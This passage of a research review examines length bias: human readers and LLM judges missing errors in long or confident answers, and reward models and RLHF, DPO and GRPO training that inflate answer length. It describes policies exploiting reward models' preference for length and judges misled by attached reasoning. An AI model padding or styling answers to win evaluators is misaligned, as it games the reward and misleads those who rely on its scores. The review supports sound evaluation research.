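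The same experiment provides some evidence that extra text can expose an error. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants rejected 30.3% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 16.7% of those with consistent ones. Because only three questions had contradictory explanations, other features of those questions may explain part of the difference. Kim and colleagues note that readers may miss contradictions in a long, complex response that takes specialized knowledge to follow.

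Kim and colleagues compared giving an explanation with giving none. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring how an explanation's length affects people's ability to reject wrong answers. Twenty-four professionals judged 15 GPT-5 responses to questions from a reasoning test. A typical question asked whether a statement about free speech depends on a certain assumption. Each response went through the reasoning and ended with a yes or no. The researchers had planted an error in seven of the 15.

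| Length of response | Wrong responses rejected | 95% interval | Correct responses accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% | 13–42% | 72% |
| Medium | 54% | 36–71% | 81% |
| Long | 31% | 17–49% | 80% |

Participants were best at rejecting wrong responses of medium length. Friedman and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that a very short response gives readers too little to think about and a very long one overwhelms them. Participants also rejected slightly more of the long wrong responses than of the short ones, so the results do not show that readers catch fewer errors as answers get longer.

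The results are also fragile. The intervals are wide, and those for medium and long responses overlap. The researchers sorted the responses into three length groups after they were written, rather than setting the lengths in advance. Only seven of the responses were wrong, so each rejection rate depends on very few questions, and one unusually easy question could have produced the peak at medium length. The regression adjusted for differences in question difficulty, but it can't do this reliably with so few questions.

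Even the "long" responses were short by current chatbot standards, since all 15 had between 42 and 150 words. The errors were also unusual because the researchers left the reasoning intact and changed only the final conclusion, so a participant could catch the error by noticing that the conclusion did not follow. Several did, and one wrote that there was "a switch at the end". Readers can't catch a false date or an invented side effect in the middle of a paragraph this way.

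Friedman and colleagues recommend that future studies set the lengths of answers deliberately and keep the information the same. To measure missed errors this way, researchers could plant one false claim in an answer, add different amounts of true but unnecessary text around it, and ask readers to mark anything they think is wrong. The researchers would also need to count the true claims that readers wrongly mark, because someone who distrusts everything in a long answer will mark the false claim too.

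### Errors that programmers and crowd workers missed

In studies of more ordinary answers, people missed many errors, but the results can't show whether length was the reason. After analyzing ChatGPT's programming answers, Kabir and colleagues ran a user study in which twelve participants, mostly students, each spent 20 minutes comparing ChatGPT's answers with human ones. Participants could search the web, read documentation and run the code, but they couldn't look up the question on Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT.

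The participants failed to recognize wrong answers 39% of the time. When the researchers asked why, seven of the 12 mentioned ChatGPT's logical explanations and its comprehensive, easy-to-read solutions. Six mentioned their own lack of expertise, although the researchers found no significant link between participants' familiarity with a topic and the errors they overlooked. Participants preferred ChatGPT's answer in 35% of 56 comparisons, and 77% of those preferred answers were wrong. The researchers' choice of questions partly explains the 77%, because ChatGPT had answered five of the eight incorrectly.

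Comprehensive answers tend to be long, so the participants' explanations suggest that length may have affected their judgments. But ChatGPT's answers also differed from the human ones in tone, structure and correctness, and the researchers did not compare long wrong answers with short ones. These programmers missed a smaller share of wrong answers than the participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment, even though the answers they read were longer. Being able to run code and look things up probably mattered more than length, though the questions and the people also differed.

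Confident wording may hide errors better than length does. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) told language models to write either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or assertively, as if they were experts. The tasks were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to questions. Crowd workers marked whether each answer contained a factual error, and the researchers carefully checked a sample to estimate the true error rate.

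| Style | Answers crowd workers marked as factually wrong | Answers researchers marked as factually wrong | Crowd rate as a share of researchers' rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

Of the three styles, the assertive answers contained errors most often, but the crowd marked them as wrong least often. The last column is only a rough guide to how many errors the crowd caught, because the crowd and the researchers may have objected to different answers. The researchers' rates are also imprecise, since they checked only 300 answers across five styles, about 60 for each.

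Hosking and colleagues noticed that the cautious answers tended to be shorter and so contained fewer claims that could be wrong. That may explain why they had fewer errors. Because the cautious and assertive answers differed in length as well as tone, some of the difference in what the crowd noticed could be due to length.

The researchers also plotted the crowd's judgments against length. Crowd workers gave longer answers higher scores until repetition became a problem. They reported more factual errors in short and long answers than in medium-length ones. The higher number in long answers may mean that readers kept noticing errors as length increased. But the researchers did not report their own error counts by length, so the share of errors in long answers that the crowd caught is unknown.

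One reason for the misses may be lack of time. Workers were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, and they earned 60 pence for each pair of answers. Median pay across the project was over £13 an hour, which suggests that a typical worker spent less than three minutes checking two answers for several kinds of error. Such a worker is much like the hurried reader in the worked example, who can check only a few claims however many there are.

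Readers' first impressions of an answer may also affect how many errors they report. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed workers an answer that a model had written for a different prompt. These answers were irrelevant but no less factual, and workers had instructions to judge facts regardless of the request, but they still reported more factual errors in them. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form an overall opinion of an answer first and let it influence their search for errors. If a long, detailed answer makes a good first impression, readers may find fewer errors in it even if they read every word, which could also explain Wu and Aji's accuracy ratings.

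### How presentation affects error detection

Layout affects how easily people can check text of a given length. In an experiment in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), people checked a model's reasoning either as ordinary text or in interactive formats. They judged the reasoning more accurately with the interactive formats, and did best with one called iGraph, which also helped them find the exact step that was wrong. Readers may miss some errors in long answers because unstructured text makes the steps hard to follow.

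Simplifying an explanation does not reliably help people catch errors. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) treats "error verifiability", or how well an explanation lets people judge whether an answer is right, as separate from accuracy. The researchers kept each answer fixed and rewrote only the explanation. Rewriting methods designed separately for math and for factual questions made answers easier to verify, mainly because people recognized more of the wrong ones. General rewriting, including changes to how confident the text sounded, did not help. A model that only learns to write shorter explanations may therefore leave its errors just as hard to find.

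## How AI models judge long answers

Unlike a hurried reader, an LLM judge processes every word of an answer, but it can still favor padding and overlook errors. In an early test, two of three judges nearly always preferred an answer that repeated itself. Judges from 2025 vary more, with some preferring padded answers and others close to neutral. Showing a judge the reasoning behind an answer can make it accept many more wrong answers, though this effect depends on more than the amount of text. Judges asked to find errors in translations tend to give longer texts lower scores.

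### Answers padded with repetition

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, tested whether repetition alone could make a judge prefer an answer. They picked 23 MT-Bench answers that contained a numbered list. GPT-4 rephrased each list without adding information, and the researchers inserted the rephrased list before the original, so a list of five items became ten. A judge failed if it preferred the padded answer to the original.

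Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each failed on 21 of 23 answers (91.3%), while GPT-4 failed on 2 (8.7%). All three called a tie when the two answers were identical.

These models are now several generations old, and even in 2023 the most capable of them usually did not rate an answer higher for repeating itself. But such a judge may still prefer longer answers. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) used GPT-4-Turbo to judge debates between models told to argue in 100, 200 or 300 words. The debaters' Elo ratings rose with word count, and the researchers concluded that the judge preferred longer arguments to shorter, more truthful ones.

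### Desirability and information mass

Hu and colleagues offer an explanation of why a judge might reject repetition and still favor long answers. They assume that

quality ∝ desirability + information mass

and that the judge chooses the answer with the higher quality. Only information mass, which they measure by entropy, depends on length. Repeating an answer adds no information and makes it less coherent, so the judge should mark it down. Relevant detail adds information, so the judge should reward it.

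The researchers tested the two parts separately, with GPT-4 as both writer and judge. To vary desirability, they prompted GPT-4 to write answers that were biased, self-contradictory, illogical or toxic, and others that were especially relevant or logical. They kept these answers' average entropy as close as possible to that of GPT-4's ordinary answers. The flawed answers won far fewer than half of their comparisons with the ordinary ones, while the relevant and logical answers won more than half. The win rate also rose with entropy across concise, ordinary and detailed answers.

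They also had GPT-4 answer the same questions at five set lengths, and compared each set with its ordinary answers, which averaged 364 words.

| Requested length | Average length | Win rate against ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 200 words | 146 words | 20.7% |
| 200–400 words | 355 words | 47.3% |
| 400–600 words | 541 words | 62.6% |
| 600–800 words | 708 words | 71.2% |
| 800–1,000 words | 913 words | 67.0% |

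Entropy rose at every step, but the win rate fell at the last one. Hu and colleagues attribute the fall to a loss of desirability, such as weaker consistency, in very long answers. They did not measure desirability separately here, so their theory could explain a rise or a fall at any length. The size of the effect is clearer than its cause. The same model's win rate rose from 21% to 71% when its answers grew from about 150 words to about 700.

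In this comparison, GPT-4 favored detailed answers about as strongly as people did. Under GPT-4's judgments, detailed answers had a win rate of 65.8% and concise ones 16.0%, a gap of 50 points. Among the 25 human raters, the rates were 61.6% and 10.8%, a gap of 51 points.

To reduce the influence of length, Hu and colleagues built AdapAlpaca, which has five sets of reference answers, each covering a different 200-word range of lengths. The judge compares a model's answer with a reference answer from the same range. AlpacaEval's correction instead adjusts the win rate statistically after the judge has chosen.

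The win rates GPT-4 assigned were within about 1 percentage point of the human raters' on AdapAlpaca, but differed by 3 to 5 points on AlpacaEval. AdapAlpaca also reduced the apparent benefit of DPO training for three sizes of Tülu 2, an open model. DPO had made the models' answers about 40% longer and raised their AlpacaEval win rates by 4.7 to 8.3 points. On AdapAlpaca, the gains were between a sixth and a third smaller, at 3.2 to 7.0 points.

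Matching by band is imprecise, since a 210-word answer can still be compared with a 390-word one. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that lengthening or shortening a reference to fit a band may change its quality. AdapAlpaca also can give a model little credit for covering a subject in fewer words, because it compares short answers only with other short answers.

### Padding and completeness

*Judging the Judges* tested five judges on expansion pairs, which show whether a judge favors padding, and truncation pairs, which show whether it notices missing content. In the 50 expansion pairs, the short versions averaged 64 words and the padded versions 178. In the 25 truncation pairs, the complete answers averaged 485 words and the cut versions about 182.

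The padding score in the table is the share of expansion pairs in which the judge chose the longer text, minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. A judge that always picks the longer text scores +1, and one with no preference scores 0.

| Judge | Padding score | Chose the complete answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 100% |
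| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 100% |

All five judges usually detected when an answer was missing content. Llama and the two Gemini models also rewarded words that added little, while GPT-4o and Claude did not.

This is good evidence that judges differ in how much they like padding, but weak evidence that any of them dislikes it. Claude's score of −0.12 means it chose the shorter text only six more times than the longer one across 50 pairs. With that many pairs, the margin of error can be as large as 0.28, so Claude may well have no preference.

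The pairs were also flawed because Gemini 2.5 Flash, which wrote them, made the "expansion" shorter than the original in 16 of the 50. The study counted a preference for whichever text was longer, so in those 16 pairs it counted a preference for the original.

Formatting had a larger effect than padding on most of these judges. When two answers had the same content, four of the five judges clearly preferred Markdown to plain prose, with scores of +0.40 to +0.76 on the same kind of scale, while GPT-4o scored +0.10. Two human annotators chose the Markdown version only 57% of the time in a sample of 30 pairs. If a model's longer answers also have more headings and lists, a judge's preference for formatting can look like a preference for length.

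### Wrong answers with reasoning attached

A judge that favors padding can still identify correct answers. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) tested whether extra text also makes judges accept wrong answers. A model answered 500 factual questions, writing out its reasoning before each brief answer. Judges saw each answer either alone or with the reasoning, and said whether they were sure the answer was correct.

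The table shows each judge's false positive rate, the share of wrong answers it accepted as correct. Tu and colleagues report these mistakes as a share of all answers, so the rates here are their figures divided by the share of answers that were wrong. Qwen3-8B is a small open model, and DeepSeek-V3.1 is much more capable.

| Judge | Qwen3-8B's answers alone | With reasoning | DeepSeek-V3.1's answers alone | With reasoning |
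|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77% | 92% | 34% | 98% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 23% | 91% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 18% | 94% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 17% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 12% | 63% |

Qwen3-8B's reasoning misled the two weaker judges but helped DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude reject wrong answers. But Claude became stricter overall, and also rejected 44% of correct answers, up from 9%.

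DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning misled every judge. The share of wrong answers that GPT-4o accepted rose from 17% to 87%, and its accuracy fell from 88% to 52%. People also accept more wrong answers when they see an explanation, but in Kim and colleagues' experiment the share rose only from 78% to 83%.

Tu and colleagues suggest that reasoning can mislead a judge because it may stay coherent after an early mistake. When Qwen3-8B had to name the girl in Green Day's "21 Guns" video, its reasoning began by placing the song on the wrong album. The rest was consistent but ended with the wrong name.

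Length alone can't explain these results. In another test, the researchers added four true but irrelevant sentences to the start of Qwen3-8B's reasoning, such as one about how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. GPT-4o then accepted 18% of all answers, down from 49%. When the same sentences came at the end, it accepted 39%. Extra text can therefore make a judge less likely to accept an answer if the text is clearly out of place, especially near the beginning.

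Some of the "wrong" answers were also debatable. The answer key gives 1957 as the year Toyota first came to the United States, so 1958 counts as an error, even though the model's reasoning describes a car that went on sale there in 1958. A judge that accepts 1958 only after reading this reasoning isn't necessarily being misled. But the effect also appeared in math, where answers are less ambiguous. Of 70 wrong answers, Qwen3-8B accepted 37 without the reasoning and 59 with it, while GPT-4o accepted one without it and six with it.

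The judges had to give their verdicts immediately, which may have made them easier to mislead. Zheng and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4 called a wrong answer correct in 14 of 20 trials on math questions. GPT-4 could solve one of the problems when asked separately, but the answers it was judging misled it. It failed in 6 trials when told to reason step by step before judging, and in 3 when given a reference solution.

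### Errors missed in long texts

Human experiments have not shown clearly whether readers miss more errors in longer texts. In *Same evaluation, more tokens*, Domhan and Zhu (2025) ran a more controlled test with LLM judges, keeping the texts and their errors the same and changing only how much a judge saw at once.

Two Amazon researchers had GPT-4o and two versions of Claude 3.5 mark the errors in machine translations. The models received a few sentences at a time, a whole document or five documents together. These inputs averaged 103, 507 and 2,713 tokens, counting the source and the translation. The models reported fewer errors in total when they received more text at once. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku also became less accurate at ranking translation systems.

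The judges may have stopped listing errors too early. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's error lists averaged about 300 tokens when it judged whole documents, but added up to about 1,000 tokens when it judged the same documents a few sentences at a time. Domhan and Zhu point out that 99% of ordinary chatbot replies are shorter than 516 tokens, so a complete list of errors would be unusually long for these models.

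Their most useful remedy supports this explanation. They showed the judge the whole document but asked it to mark errors in only one sentence at a time, and the number of reported errors then changed much less with length. The judge still received the full text, so input length can't have been the main obstacle. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on human error annotations for texts of all three lengths also largely solved the problem, while adding five examples of similar length to the prompt barely helped.

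A judge can report errors that aren't there, so more reported errors don't always mean better judging. The fine-tuned GPT-4o reported fewer errors in the shorter texts than the other methods did, but still ranked translation systems well. For long documents, though, judging one sentence at a time brought the marked errors closer to those human annotators found, so at least some of the errors that judges had left out were real.

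Scientific papers are a harder test. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced SPOT, a benchmark of 83 papers with 91 errors that the papers' authors had acknowledged. The papers averaged about 12,900 tokens and 18 images. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors, and only 6.1% of the errors it reported matched known ones.

Some of o3's mistakes came from failing to connect distant parts of a paper. In one case, it reported a contradiction between two acid concentrations, when one was for the acid before mixing and the other was for the final mixture. The paper mentioned the second figure only once. But many of the errors in SPOT take expert knowledge to find, so o3's low score may reflect the difficulty of the errors more than the length of the papers. The result is also limited to models from the spring of 2025.

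### Translation metrics that penalize length

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Penalizing Length*, found what looks like the opposite problem. They took professional translations that they considered error-free, in ten target languages, and made passages of one to five consecutive segments from each, so the added text could contribute only correct content. They scored the passages with two trained translation metrics, MetricX-24 and CometKiwi, and two judging methods based on Gemini 2.5.

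All four methods gave lower scores to longer passages. Going from one segment to five lowered the average score by 1.5 to 8.5 points on a 100-point scale, depending on the method and the language. A minor error takes off 4 points and a major one 20, so the largest drop is equivalent to about two minor errors that did not exist.

These results and those of Domhan and Zhu can both be true. Suppose a judge reports one error in each of five segments when it sees them separately, but only three errors in total when it sees them together. It has reported fewer errors for the same text, as in the Amazon study. But the five-segment passage still has more reported errors than any single segment, so it gets a lower score. The studies differ in that the Amazon researchers' translations contained real errors that a judge could miss, while the errors reported in Zhang and colleagues' passages were mostly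 false alarms.

If a judge wrongly flags problems at a steady rate per sentence and deducts points for each one, longer passages will score lower even if the judge doesn't penalize length itself.

However, MetricX-24 seems to have learned to associate length with errors. Long translations without errors were rare in its training data. The bias shrank when Zhang and colleagues trained a version to predict errors per unit of length, but using a larger model did not reliably help.

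The evidence that metrics prefer the shorter of two translations is weaker. The researchers paired rewordings of the same text that two bilingual raters considered equal in quality. MetricX-24 preferred the shorter one 56.0% of the time for translations from English and 51.7% for translations into English. CometKiwi did so 50.4% and 60.4% of the time, respectively. Two of the four figures are close to the 50% expected without bias. The experiment did not include LLM judges.

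### Effects of the task and instructions

Differences in task may help explain why judges reward length in some studies and penalize it in others. Once a translation fully conveys its source text, extra words can't make it more complete and may count as errors. An answer to an open question has no fixed content to convey, so more detail can make it more useful.

The scoring method may also matter. A judge that deducts points for each error has more chances to do so in a longer text, while one that picks the better of two answers can give credit for added detail. This explanation is plausible, but the studies also used different judges and texts, so they do not test it directly.

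*Judging the Judges* tested the effect of instructions by changing the prompt while keeping the same judges and pairs. With a minimal prompt, GPT-4o's padding score was −0.04. It rose to +0.26 when the prompt asked for step-by-step analysis, and to +0.28 with a combined method that added a scoring rubric and judged each pair in both orders. With the same two changes, Claude Sonnet 4's score rose from −0.12 to +0.06 and +0.14. Claude's increases are small enough to be due to chance, but GPT-4o's are harder to attribute to chance.

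GPT-4o's score rose almost as much without the rubric, so the rubric probably explains little of the increase, even though its criteria of completeness and depth of reasoning might encourage a judge to reward elaboration. Another possible reason for the increase is that step-by-step analysis makes some judges less likely to call a tie. On MT-Bench, it reduced Claude's ties from 24% of comparisons to 4%. A judge that rarely calls ties may use length to choose between two equally good answers.

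Telling a judge to ignore length does not reliably prevent length bias. MT-Bench's standard prompt already includes this instruction, and Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 presumably received it when they chose the repeated lists.

Matching human judgments more closely may not remove the bias either. The combined method raised Claude's agreement with human verdicts on MT-Bench from 58.0% to 69.5%, but it also gave Claude its highest padding score. If the human raters favor longer answers, adjusting a judge to agree with them may teach it the same bias.

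## How reward models and training turn the preference into longer answers

Raters chose the longer answer in only 55.7% of WebGPT's comparisons. Yet when Singhal and colleagues trained a model on those comparisons, its answers grew from an average of 100 tokens to 230. A small preference can have such a large effect because the reward model may rely on length more than the raters did, and because training can push the policy toward longer answers even if they score only slightly higher.

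Newer reward models favor length much less, and some penalize it in math solutions, but answers still doubled in length during training with one of them. Judges also don't cause all of the growth, because a common training formula penalizes long wrong answers less than short ones, even when a program does the grading.

### How a small difference in score becomes a large difference in behavior

Ideally, RLHF multiplies the odds between two answers by exp(d/β), where d is the difference in their scores. The rule is easy to derive when a prompt has only two possible answers, one long and one short. Suppose the starting model writes the long answer with probability q, the trained policy writes it with probability p, and the long answer scores d higher. Leaving out a constant, the average reward minus the KL penalty is then

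p × d − β × [p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))]

The policy maximizes this, and setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives

ln(p/(1 − p)) = ln(q/(1 − q)) + d/β

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 55.7% preference for the long answer corresponds to a score difference of ln(0.557/0.443), or about 0.23. If β is 0.1 and the starting model writes the two answers equally often, training raises the odds of the long answer from 1 to exp(2.29), or about 9.9, so the trained policy writes it 91% of the time.

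The table shows the same calculation for other values of β and for a starting model that rarely writes the long answer. The values 0.12 and 0.04 are the penalty strengths that Singhal and colleagues used.

| β | Long answer after training, starting from 50% | Starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.7% | 12% |
| 0.12 | 87% | 43% |
| 0.1 | 91% | 52% |
| 0.04 | 99.7% | 97% |

At β = 1, a policy that starts from an even split writes the long answer exactly as often as the raters preferred it. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) points out that this match disappears when the starting split is uneven, as the last column shows. Without the penalty, the best policy always writes the highest-scoring answer, according to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026). Raters who preferred the long answer 50.1% of the time would then have the same effect as raters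 who always preferred it.

A developer could limit the amplification by raising β, but this also limits what else the policy can learn from the reward. Singhal and colleagues found that values above 0.12 hindered training.

A real policy can produce a vast number of answers, whose scores depend on much more than length. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyzes the same reweighting for the habit of agreeing with users, and shows that under strong optimization, rare answers with extremely high scores can affect the result more than the average score does. By the same logic, a few extremely high-scoring short answers could make a policy's answers shorter even if long answers score higher on average. The two-answer example shows how much training can amplify a small preference, but it doesn't predict how long any particular model's answers will be.

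### Reward models that mostly follow length

The calculation assumes that the reward model learned the raters' preference for length at its true size. Singhal and colleagues trained reward models from a Llama model with 7 billion parameters and found that these models relied on length much more heavily than the raters did. For each prompt, the researchers generated eight answers and measured the correlation between an answer's length and its score.

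| Dataset | Longer answer preferred in the data | Reward model's accuracy | Correlation of score with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 |
| Stack Exchange | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 |

A correlation of 0.72 means length alone accounts for about half of the variation in scores among answers to the same prompt. The WebGPT reward model predicted the raters' choices only about 6 percentage points better than the rule "pick the longer answer".

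WebGPT's data had the weakest preference for length, but its reward model's scores had the strongest correlation with length, possibly because the model learned little else from the data. The researchers trained reward models for five passes through each dataset and tracked how far the preferred answer in each pair scored above the other. For most pairs, this difference stayed close to zero, so the models never really learned to tell the two answers apart.

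The models made few confident predictions, and in those they usually chose the longer answer, both when they were right and when they were wrong. Singhal and colleagues suspect that a small set of easy pairs, in which the longer answer is also the preferred one, has a disproportionate effect on what the model learns.

If raters' reasons for preferring a response are subtle and inconsistent, it makes sense that a reward model would rely on length. It can measure length almost perfectly, and using it reduces the training loss a little, while a response's accuracy or good judgment is much harder to detect. A larger reward model, with 13 billion parameters, was only slightly more accurate.

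### How PPO increases reward

Singhal and colleagues then used PPO to train a policy against each reward model. To see how much of the higher reward came from length, they sorted the answers into 20-token length bands and measured how much the average reward rose within each band. On WebGPT, the average reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 among answers of similar length.

| Dataset | Average length before PPO | After PPO | Share of reward gain at similar length | Same share with β = 0.12 |
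|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 2% | 15% |
| Stack Exchange | 203 | 257 | 53% | 57% |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 27% | 19% |

The 2% figure is imprecise because PPO lengthened the WebGPT answers so much that few had a counterpart of similar length from before training. The stricter penalty kept the answers shorter and allowed a fairer comparison, but most of the gain on WebGPT and RLCD still came from length. Stack Exchange looks better partly because its answers had less room to grow, since the starting model already averaged 203 tokens and the cap was about 256.

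When asked why adults don't roll out of bed, the model answered before PPO with one sentence about muscle memory. Afterward, it wrote seven sentences, adding that moving in one's sleep can be painful, that some people choose to stay in one position and that medication might help. But in another case, the longer answer was also better. Before PPO, the model answered that a magnet can separate paper cups from plastic cups. Afterward, it correctly chose iron nails and aluminum nails and explained at length why the other options were wrong.

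To test how much the learned reward models contributed beyond length, the researchers replaced them with a formula that ignores content:

reward = 1 − |length/L − 1|

L is a target length, which was 156 tokens for WebGPT, so a 78-token answer would score 0.5 and a 156-token answer would score 1, regardless of content. As another comparison, the researchers had the starting model write eight answers and kept the longest. A panel of 12 simulated annotators, all built on OpenAI models, compared the results with the starting model's ordinary answers to 500 prompts. The table gives win rates, with average lengths in tokens in parentheses.

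| Method | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with the length formula | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| PPO with the length formula and no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The length formula did about as well as reward models trained on thousands of comparisons. A preference for long answers among the simulated annotators can't fully explain this result. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers averaged 141 tokens but did no better than the starting model's ordinary answers. The length formula produced shorter answers, at 118 tokens, that won 56% of the time.

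Singhal and colleagues think the KL penalty explains this result. A policy can reach a target length by repeating itself, but the starting model would rarely write such text, so the penalty discourages repetition. Adding description may lengthen an answer with a smaller penalty. Without the penalty, answers on WebGPT and RLCD were longer but won less often, which fits this explanation. Training for length may therefore have made the answers somewhat more informative, though the study had no human judges to confirm this.

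### Attempts to stop the growth

The researchers tried several changes to PPO: tripling the KL penalty, leaving long answers out of the updates, reducing the reward for longer answers, and rescaling rewards using a running mean and standard deviation. When training succeeded, each change usually produced shorter answers than standard PPO, but the answers were always longer than the starting model's.

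On WebGPT, rescaling the rewards reduced the average answer to 128 tokens. The simulated annotators preferred these answers to standard PPO's 230-token answers 49% of the time, so the roughly 100 extra tokens made almost no difference to their preferences. The length penalty shortened RLCD answers from 94 to 72 tokens, but they won only 44% of comparisons with standard PPO. The same penalty stopped the reward from rising at all on WebGPT and Stack Exchange, and leaving out long answers did the same on Stack Exchange and RLCD.

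Changing PPO didn't remove the dependence on length, so the researchers also changed the preference data. They balanced each dataset by removing pairs until the longer answer won about as often as the shorter one, whatever the difference in length. The results varied widely.

| Dataset | Correlation before balancing | After balancing | Accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 0.72 | −0.13 | 61.5% | 52.6% |
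| Stack Exchange | 0.55 | −0.09 | 70% | 61.9% |
| RLCD | 0.67 | 0.62 | 80% | 73.1% |

Balancing the data so that longer and shorter answers won equally often removed the reward model's preference for length on WebGPT, but left the model barely better than guessing. On RLCD, balancing hardly changed the correlation between reward and length, so it does not guarantee a reward model that ignores length.

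Balancing worked best on Stack Exchange. The resulting policy's answers averaged 148 tokens, compared with 203 for the starting model and 257 for standard PPO, and they beat standard PPO's answers 57% of the time. This is the most encouraging result in the study, because any preference for length among the simulated annotators would have favored standard PPO.

Adding mismatched answers to the data also helped in part. These extra pairs trained the reward model to score even the losing answer to a question above a good answer to a different question. On WebGPT, this halved the correlation between reward and length, to 0.35, without reducing accuracy. But the policies still wrote longer answers than the starting models on all three datasets, and on RLCD their answers were longer than standard PPO's. No change worked in every setting, which is one reason later researchers have looked for more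 targeted corrections.

DPO also lengthened answers, even though it uses no separate reward model. Answers grew from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 248 on Stack Exchange and from 59 to 68 on RLCD.

PPO did not lengthen answers, however, when Singhal and colleagues used a reward model trained on comparisons of harmlessness. This model's scores fell as answers got longer, with a correlation of about −0.3. Refusals are often both short and harmless, so the result is consistent with the idea that answers grow longer mainly because of what judges reward, not because of PPO itself.

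### Newer reward models

The reward models in that study date from 2023, and developers have since curated preference data to reduce length bias. Fein and colleagues tested an older reward model, based on the DeBERTa language model, and four newer ones from the Skywork project and the research institute AllenAI. The first column of figures shows how often each model scored a concise, correct math solution above an incorrect one. The second shows how often it did so when the correct solution was replaced with a version nearly three times as long.

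| Reward model | Correct solution is concise | Correct solution is wordy | Change | Correlation with length in chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 | 0.17 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 | 0.09 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 | 0.07 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 | −0.06 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 | 0.13 |

DeBERTa did no better than guessing when the two solutions were about equally long, so it had no real ability to recognize correct ones. Its 83.7% looks like the best score in the wordy column, but it came from choosing the wordy solution for its length.

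The newer models favor shorter answers instead. AllenAI's model preferred the correct solution 81.2% of the time when that solution was concise but only 56.2% when it was wordy. In 44% of the comparisons with a wordy correct solution, the model scored a shorter, incorrect one higher. Fein and colleagues think that attempts to remove the preference for long answers went too far and taught the models to penalize length.

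This explanation is plausible, but the test doesn't establish it. A small language model wrote the wordy solutions, and any mistakes it introduced would justify a lower score. The researchers found a pattern in the reward models' internal activations that distinguished wordy solutions from concise ones, and removing it raised the AllenAI model's accuracy on wordy solutions from 56.2% to 75.5%. But if the rewriting often added mistakes, the pattern could reflect those as well as length.

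The last column of the table, a closer measure of what matters in training, shows the correlation between length and score among 64 answers generated for each of 512 chat prompts. Three of the four newer models slightly favored longer answers, although all four had penalized wordy math solutions. A reward model's length bias can therefore differ between tasks.

These correlations are far below the 0.55 to 0.72 in the 2023 study, but different models wrote the answers, so the comparison is rough. A small correlation in chat, such as DeBERTa's 0.17, doesn't rule out a large bias elsewhere.

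The correlation between length and reward is more informative when calculated among answers to the same prompt, because a policy learns which answer to give to a particular prompt. Correlations across different prompts are higher, ranging from 0.27 to 0.47 for the newer models on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. Some questions call for longer answers and may also produce higher scores for unrelated reasons, which could raise these correlations.

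Even a weak preference for length may cause problems in training. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen3 models with GRPO, using Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model. Fein and colleagues had measured a correlation of 0.13 between that reward model's scores and response length in chat.

On Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of difficult chat prompts, the larger model's answers grew from 1,171 tokens to 2,343, while its score rose from 77.2 to 90.6. Another run reduced each reward according to the answer's length relative to others in its group. The model then averaged 1,178 tokens and scored 92.8, so it did not need the extra length to improve.

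With ordinary GRPO, the smaller model's answers got much longer on both AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard-Auto. On AlpacaEval, they grew from 737 to 1,993 tokens, and the model's score fell from 40.1 to 33.9. Its Arena-Hard-Auto score rose from 66.6 to 85.8 over the same training, so the benchmarks give conflicting evidence about whether the model improved.

### How GRPO can lengthen answers without a judge

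Li and colleagues blame the reward model for this growth, but GRPO can also lengthen answers when no judge is involved. GRPO measures how each answer did against the rest of its group by calculating an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) showed in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that the standard formula creates a bias by dividing each answer's update by its number of tokens.

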